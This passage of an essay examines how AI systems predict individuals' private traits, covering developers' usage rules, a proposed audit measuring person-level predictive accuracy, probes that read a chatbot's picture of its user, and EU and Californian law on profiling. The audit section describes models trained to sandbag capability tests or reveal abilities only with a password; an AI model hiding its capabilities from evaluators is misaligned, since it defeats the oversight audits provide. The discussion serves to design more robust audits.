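A limit that covered only third parties would preserve most of this help, because the pupil and the person asking about rope are users talking to the system about themselves. A chatbot could notice that a user is in trouble and still decline to guess whether her colleague is gay. Samaritans Radar also looked for signs of distress, but in the tweets of people who hadn't asked it for anything.

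However, people often want advice about someone else. Ruth might ask how to support Martin if he starts drinking again, and an employee might ask how her manager will react to a request for a raise. A chatbot also can't easily tell whose words it is reading. A man could paste in his former girlfriend's posts, claim he wrote them, and ask what they reveal about him. OpenAI has noticed a similar loophole in political persuasion. Its models shouldn't tailor political arguments even to a user who asks for them, because people could otherwise get them by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

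Developers could instead forbid inferences about sensitive traits such as health, religion and sexual orientation. They could list these traits and train the model on them one at a time. But someone's risk of suicide is a sensitive fact about their health, so the list would need an exception for safety. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a similar exception, banning systems that infer people's emotions "except for medical or safety reasons". The rule would then depend on why someone makes an inference as well as what it is about.

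Limits on purpose fit most of the moral arguments best, since they let a doctor infer a pregnancy but stop an employer from doing so. They are also the hardest to train into a model, because its only information about a user's purpose is what the user chooses to tell it. "How will she react if I tell her husband?" could come from a worried friend or a blackmailer. The company that runs the model can also compare the requests an account makes. If one account submits 5,000 strangers' posts and asks the same question about each, its owner is probably not looking for advice about a friend. The company can suspend such an account without changing the model.

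The combination with the fewest drawbacks is probably to let a system predict its users for their own benefit, give advice about other people freely when it doesn't depend on guessing their secrets, and refuse to infer listed traits of identifiable third parties unless someone's safety is at stake. This would restrict what the system states and what people can use it for. It wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks making the prediction is wrong even if the system never discloses it.

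### What developers' rules say about profiling

The leading developers publish rules that restrict profiling, mostly by limiting disclosure and use. OpenAI forbids its models to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is online. This is a root rule, which users and outside developers can't override. A model may provide a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. The rule doesn't mention inferences, so it isn't clear whether a guess about the mayor's health would count as information about her.

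Under another of OpenAI's rules, a model may translate, classify or analyze sensitive text that a user pastes in, for example by turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. But it may not "create or infer missing parts" of content that the rules would otherwise forbid. Read strictly, this would stop a model from working out a woman's address from her posts, though neither of OpenAI's examples for this rule involves an inference. OpenAI also forbids political messages that exploit a particular person, such as a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities. These rules come from the October 2025 version of the document, and OpenAI's release notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions describe no change to the rules on privacy.

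Anthropic's policy for its customers is more explicit about profiles. Its main ban is on combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure without the consent of the people concerned, and it applies only if the profile furthers something else the policy prohibits. Customers also may not compile dossiers to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone.

Some of Anthropic's other bans apply to the prediction itself. Customers may not score people on their trustworthiness or social behavior without notifying them or getting their consent, or use biometric data to categorize people by inferred race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. As these rules are worded, a customer could break them with a score that nobody used. In *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, Anthropic also tells customers not to have AI agents collect or analyze personal information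 to build profiles based on protected attributes or sensitive characteristics.

The policy sets separate requirements for decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and housing. A qualified person has to review the AI's recommendation, and the customer has to tell the person affected that AI played a part. An employer that used a forecast of who will quit to set people's pay or shifts would have to meet both requirements. If it only kept the forecast on file, they probably wouldn't apply, because Anthropic exempts internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation. Anthropic may also agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. On the republican view, this exception is the most worrying, because few companies have as much power over people as their governments do.

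Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without legally required consent. It also bans automated decisions that seriously damage people's rights in areas such as employment and healthcare, unless a human supervises them. These rules cover how someone gets the data for a prediction and how they use the result.

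Usage policies bind customers, so developers have to train the models separately. Anthropic says in a privacy notice that it has trained its models to respect privacy, using a written set of principles. In the current principles, *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic generally favors good judgment over strict rules because it thinks rigid rules can defeat their own purpose. It accepts that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. A model that uses judgment can help Ruth and turn away the blackmailer, but if a stranger pastes a woman's posts into a chat, she can't know in advance what the model will tell him.

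## How a limit could be audited, and what the law covers

A company could promise that its chatbot doesn't predict individuals too accurately, but outsiders would need a way to check. Refusals don't show what a model can do, and its raw accuracy may come mostly from what could be predicted without a person's data, so an auditor has to measure how much that data improves the predictions.

### An audit in five steps

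1. Recruit volunteers who agree to hand over their records and to let a model predict them.
2. Choose a cut-off date. The model may use records from before it, such as a year of messages to a chatbot, and the auditor holds back answers or acts from after it.
3. Build the best baseline that ignores personal history, using demographics and other volunteers' answers to the same questions.
4. Ask the volunteers some of the questions again two weeks later, to measure their test-retest consistency.
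5. Give the model each person's records and score its forecasts. Then repeat the test with the records swapped between volunteers. If the model does just as well with a stranger's records, it has learned nothing about the individual.

The Columbia study of digital twins followed much of this design. Peng and colleagues registered their outcomes and main measures in advance, so they couldn't pick flattering ones afterwards. They also asked experts to predict how the twins would perform. The experts were mostly wrong, which is a good reason to run audits instead of asking for opinions. For privacy reasons, the team can't share the identifiers that other researchers would need to recontact the participants, so a regulator that wanted independent audits would need its own panel.

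Suppose an auditor asks a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a volunteer would change phone company to save $5 a month, and the model answers with a probability. The auditor can use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores mean better forecasts. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no.

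The baseline scores 0.20, roughly what you get by forecasting 28% for everybody when 28% of people say yes. With personal records, the model scores 0.17. Using each volunteer's first answer to predict the second scores 0.10, which means that people changed their answers 10% of the time. The share of the person-level gap that the model captures is

$$\frac{\text{baseline} - \text{model}}{\text{baseline} - \text{retest}} = \frac{0.20 - 0.17}{0.20 - 0.10} = 30\%$$

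The same result would be only 15% if measured as ordinary skill, which divides the improvement by the improvement needed to reach a perfect score of zero (0.03 ÷ 0.20). A rule would have to specify which figure it limits.

It would also have to specify how the auditor uses the retest. Treating a first answer as certain is slightly overconfident. If the auditor instead forecasts an 82% chance of yes for people who said yes the first time, and 7% for people who said no, the retest score improves to about 0.09 and the model's share falls to 27%. One-off acts such as resigning have no retest. For these, the auditor could compare the model's forecasts with people's own forecasts of what they will do, though people are often wrong about themselves.

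### Where to set the cap

A regulator could decide that no general-purpose model may capture more than, say, 25% of the gap. The model in the example would fail, but perhaps only by chance, because a small audit can't reliably tell whether a model this close to the limit exceeds it. If the model's improvement varies between volunteers with a standard deviation of 0.15, an audit of 1,000 people gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 39%, even if the baseline and retest scores are exact. With 4,000 people, the interval narrows to about 25% to 35%.

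A model with a low average can also predict some people very accurately. For example, it might close 90% of the gap for 100 volunteers and 12% for the other 900. If everyone's gap is the same size, the average is about 20% and the model passes, even though it comes close to the practical ceiling for one person in ten. Those people might have something in common, such as having told the chatbot far more about themselves.

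A second cap, on the most predictable tenth of people, would help. But if the auditor chooses that tenth by their scores, some people will be included by chance, and the cap will look tighter than it is. The auditor can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the people and the other half to score them.

The same problem arises when an audit averages across topics. A model might predict nothing about people's taste in food and nearly everything about their politics, and still pass. The auditor would have to report sensitive topics separately. Even then, a cap on the person-level gap wouldn't restrict what can be predicted from the baseline information. If demographics alone reveal how someone votes, a model can reveal it too without capturing any of the gap.

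### How an audit can mislead

Poor prompting makes a model look less capable than it is. Ahn's regression, for instance, extracted more information from the digital twins' records than the language models did. An auditor should therefore try many prompts, train a copy of the model on some volunteers and test it on the rest, and fit an ordinary regression to the same records. Which of these tests are relevant depends on whom the limit is meant to restrain, because a chatbot's users can only prompt it, while the company that owns it can do all three.

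Developers have little reason to help auditors measure a model's full ability, because under a cap they want a low score. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can be trained to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests. Auditors can partly check for this by fine-tuning the model. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring it back. Users can do the same to a model with downloadable weights, so passing an audit before release means little for such a model.

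Leakage makes a model look more capable than it is, but an auditor can mostly prevent it by writing new questions after the model is trained. It's harder to decide what to do when the answer is in a volunteer's own records. For example, if a volunteer has told a chatbot that she booked a moving van, that message nearly reveals that she is about to move. Removing such messages gives the auditor a better measure of the model's ability to infer, but a worse estimate of what the company could know.

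An audit also has to make the predictions that the limit is meant to prevent. The volunteers' consent answers most of this objection, but their messages also include friends and relatives who haven't consented. The auditor should make no forecasts about those people, and can delete the volunteers' individual forecasts after scoring them. People willing to hand over a year of messages may also be unusually open, and so easier to predict than other people. A careful audit also produces a method for predicting people well, which is a reason to publish only the score.

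### Reading the model's picture of a user

An audit of forecasts measures what a model can predict when someone asks, but it doesn't reveal what the model has already inferred about a user who never asked for a prediction. Some researchers try to read those inferences directly from the numbers inside the system.

Yida Chen and colleagues did this in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They generated conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education and social class, ran them through a version of Llama 2, and recorded its internal activity. Then they trained a probe, a simple formula that turns the activity $h$ into a probability that the user has some trait:

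$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate, for example, conversations with older users from conversations with younger ones. The probes identified the traits well in conversations they hadn't been trained on. Chen's team also built a dashboard that displayed the results during a chat and let people change them. They tested it with 19 participants, many of whom liked being able to see how the chatbot represented them.

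A probe covers only the traits it was trained on. In 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, took a more flexible approach by training one language model to take another's activity as input and answer questions about the user in plain language. A later Transluce system first compresses the activity into a short list of concepts, so a person can inspect what the answer was based on.

If one of these readers finds a trait, the model's activity contains the information needed to infer it, but the model may not be using that information. A probe can even learn patterns that play no role in how the model works. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and seeing how well it does. A second language model is more prone to the problem than a simple probe, because it might find traces of the user's words in the activity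 and infer something that the first model never inferred.

Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence that it uses a trait than reading the trait from that activity does. When Chen's team pushed a chatbot's activity toward "high social class" or "low social class", its answers to the same question changed, so the model does use something like an estimate of the user's class. The directions in the activity that were best for reading a trait weren't the best for changing the answers.

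Finding nothing proves much less, because the model may store the trait in a form the reader misses, or work it out only when it needs the trait to answer a question. The synthetic users are another weakness. A language model playing a working-class woman may write like a stereotype of one, and a probe trained on that writing may detect only stereotypes. All these methods also need access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor depends on the developer's cooperation. A company that owns such a reader also has a new way to profile its users, including on subjects its chatbot would refuse to discuss.

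### When European law covers a prediction

Neither EU nor Californian privacy law caps how accurately a system may predict someone. EU law may even discourage making predictions less accurate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and the EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk. A developer that deliberately made a hiring tool worse at predicting applicants might have trouble under both laws.

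The GDPR applies to making a prediction, whether or not anyone uses it. Its definition of profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's work performance, health, interests, behavior or movements. A company that does this needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. The person can usually ask for a copy of the prediction. The law therefore covers a forecast that an employee will quit, even if nobody reads it. Ruth's private forecast about Martin falls outside the law because the GDPR covers only computer processing and organized files, and exempts purely personal activities.

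The clearest example is a case against Austria's postal company, which calculated how likely people were to be interested in election advertising from particular parties. According to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*, it did this for about 2.2 million people without their consent, stored the results and sold some of them. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), decided that these "party affinities" were sensitive data about political opinions, even though they were only statistical guesses. The company had assumed they weren't personal data, so it never checked whether they were sensitive. The court found the company grossly negligent, but counted the mistake in its favor when setting the fine.

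One of the people in the database sued separately. The company had linked him to a party he found offensive, and he asked for €1,000 for his upset and loss of trust, although it hadn't passed his data to anyone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. He had to show that he had suffered damage, though it didn't have to be serious. A regulator can therefore punish a company for an unlawful prediction that harmed no one, but a court will compensate only people who were harmed. If nobody used a prediction and the person never learned of it, they would find it very hard to claim anything.

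### Sensitive facts by deduction

The GDPR generally bans processing data that reveal someone's health, politics, religion or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. European courts have read "reveal" broadly enough to include inference. *NADA Austria and Others* (2026) concerned four athletes who didn't want Austrian anti-doping bodies to publish their bans online. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notice of a ban isn't normally health data, but can be if it names the substance or its type and a reader could combine this with other information to deduce something about the athlete's past, current or future health. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) interprets the ruling as covering information that reveals a risk of future illness. On that reading, an estimate of cancer risk like Angelina Jolie's is health data even though she was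 well.

PPC Land's *German court finds shopping cart data may qualify as sensitive under GDPR* reports that a court in Wiesbaden, relying on a 2024 judgment of the Court of Justice, found that shopping-cart data can be sensitive even if no one processes them in order to reveal a person's health or sex life. A data protection authority had argued that this purpose was required. The ruling is close to Rumbold and Wilson's view that privacy covers what others can infer from things people reveal. Applied strictly, though, the rule could make almost any shopping list sensitive. Companies would then need consent for nearly everything or, more likely, would ignore the rule.

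The law protects people much less from the general patterns behind a prediction. In June 2026 the same Austrian court ruled on a man's request to see the statistics behind his credit score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that a probability about a particular person is personal data, whether it concerns the past or the future and whether or not it is accurate, but that macroeconomic figures used in the calculation aren't. A person's rights over her own score therefore don't extend to such general inputs, which leaves most of what Mühlhoff calls prediction power untouched.

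### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers how predictions are used. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, including profiling, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are based on consent, required for a contract, or authorized by law.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a company that calculates a score is itself making an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Whether a company may make a prediction can therefore depend on how another company uses it. In September 2025, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, Austria's data protection authority barred a credit agency from calculating and passing on a complainant's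 scores for automated decisions unless the complainant agreed.

People can also demand an explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because software had judged her a poor credit risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that she was entitled to know which of her data the scoring company had used and how. Handing over the algorithm wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company believes the explanation would expose a trade secret, it has to show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

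Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a score that nobody relies on. The GDPR's general rules cover the employer's forecast of who will quit for as long as it stays on file, but Article 22 applies only if software uses the forecast to make a decision, such as whose contract to renew.

The EU is revising the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data and rewriting Article 22, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft from the member states had dropped both changes. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data but would allow some use of sensitive data to train AI models,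 with safeguards. The European Parliament still has to agree on its own position. *Digital Omnibus* (December 2026), by Sweden's main employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that splits in the largest party group have paused the talks.

### Predictions that the AI Act bans

The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has banned a few kinds of prediction since February 2025.

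| What the AI Act bans | Does it cover a prediction nobody acts on? |
|---|---|
| Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Yes |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits | Yes |
| Inferring workers' or students' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes |
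| Scoring people on their social behavior or personality | Only if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |

The ban on predicting crime is the closest EU law comes to a rule that some predictions about individuals are wrong in themselves. It covers using an AI system to make the assessment, so a police force that ran the software and ignored the result would still break it, and greater accuracy is no defense. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and says people should be judged on what they have done, never on predictions drawn only from characteristics such as their nationality, their debts or the type of car they drive. This resembles Véliz's argument that people should have the chance to defy the odds, although the preamble refers to judging people, which goes beyond predicting what they will do.

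The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime, and the ban mostly doesn't cover forecasts about places instead of people. A police force could try to avoid the ban by adding one old arrest to a profile, and courts will have to decide whether that is enough. The EU has since amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, describes the changes as simplifying compliance, keeping the law's main provisions and adding a ban on "nudifier" apps.

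### Inferences in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, behavior, attitudes, intelligence or similar characteristics. As in Europe, the inference counts even if nobody acts on the profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see such inferences even when a business drew them itself from public records, though the business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets about how it did so.

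The right to delete is narrower. It covers only information that a business collected from the person, so the business may be able to keep what it has inferred about her. People can also limit how a business uses their sensitive information, but only if the business handles it for the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. In Germany, by contrast, the Wiesbaden court refused to require an intention to infer.

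An amendment in force since 2025 recognizes that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. It's unclear how this applies to a model that has stored nothing about a woman but could infer her address from her posts. The information might exist only once the model has inferred it. If the ability to infer it is enough, nearly every capable model contains personal information about nearly everyone, and no developer could delete it.

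California's newer rules on automated decisions mostly govern how predictions are used. From January 2027, businesses that rely on automated tools for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare must notify people and often let them opt out. Earlier drafts would have extended these rights to extensive profiling, but the regulator removed that part. Businesses must still assess the risks before systematically observing workers, job applicants or students to infer things such as their performance, health or reliability. This duty applies to the inference itself, but a business can usually go ahead once it has done the assessment.

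Colorado's privacy rules are stricter about sensitive subjects. They require consent for inferences about matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation, with a narrow exception for some inferences that a business deletes within 24 hours. Few American rules come closer to regulating prediction itself. Several other states, including Virginia, let people opt out of profiling only when it is used in important decisions.

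### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data. People can correct a wrong address, but they have few ways to challenge what a company infers from a correct one. Two rulings of the Court of Justice illustrate the problem. In 2014 the court held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application wasn't personal data, although the facts it contained about the applicant were. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam were personal data, but that the candidate couldn't use data protection law to correct his answers afterwards.

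Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right that would cover high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before making such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards. A lender that judged borrowers by their Facebook friends might be unable to justify using that data, even if its method worked.

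This would partly solve the unfalsifiability problem, because a person who can't yet disprove a forecast could challenge the reasoning behind it. But it would cover only inferences that matter for decisions, not prediction by itself. Companies would also dispute what counts as reasonable, and regulators would have to settle that one industry at a time.

Ikenna Ogbogu, a Harvard undergraduate, argues in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (2026) that American privacy law is built around records that people can see, correct or delete, and so does not address a model's ability to infer what no record contains. He wants companies that deploy large models at scale to audit what the models can infer about people from ordinary interactions and to publish risk assessments, subject to independent review.

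The person-level audit could supply the numbers for both proposals, but the same number would have different implications for each. To Wachter and Mittelstadt, a model that captured only 5% of the gap would be a poor basis for a decision about anyone, while one that captured 80% would at least pass the test of reliability. The 80% model would be the more worrying one under a cap on accuracy, or given Ogbogu's concern about what models can infer.
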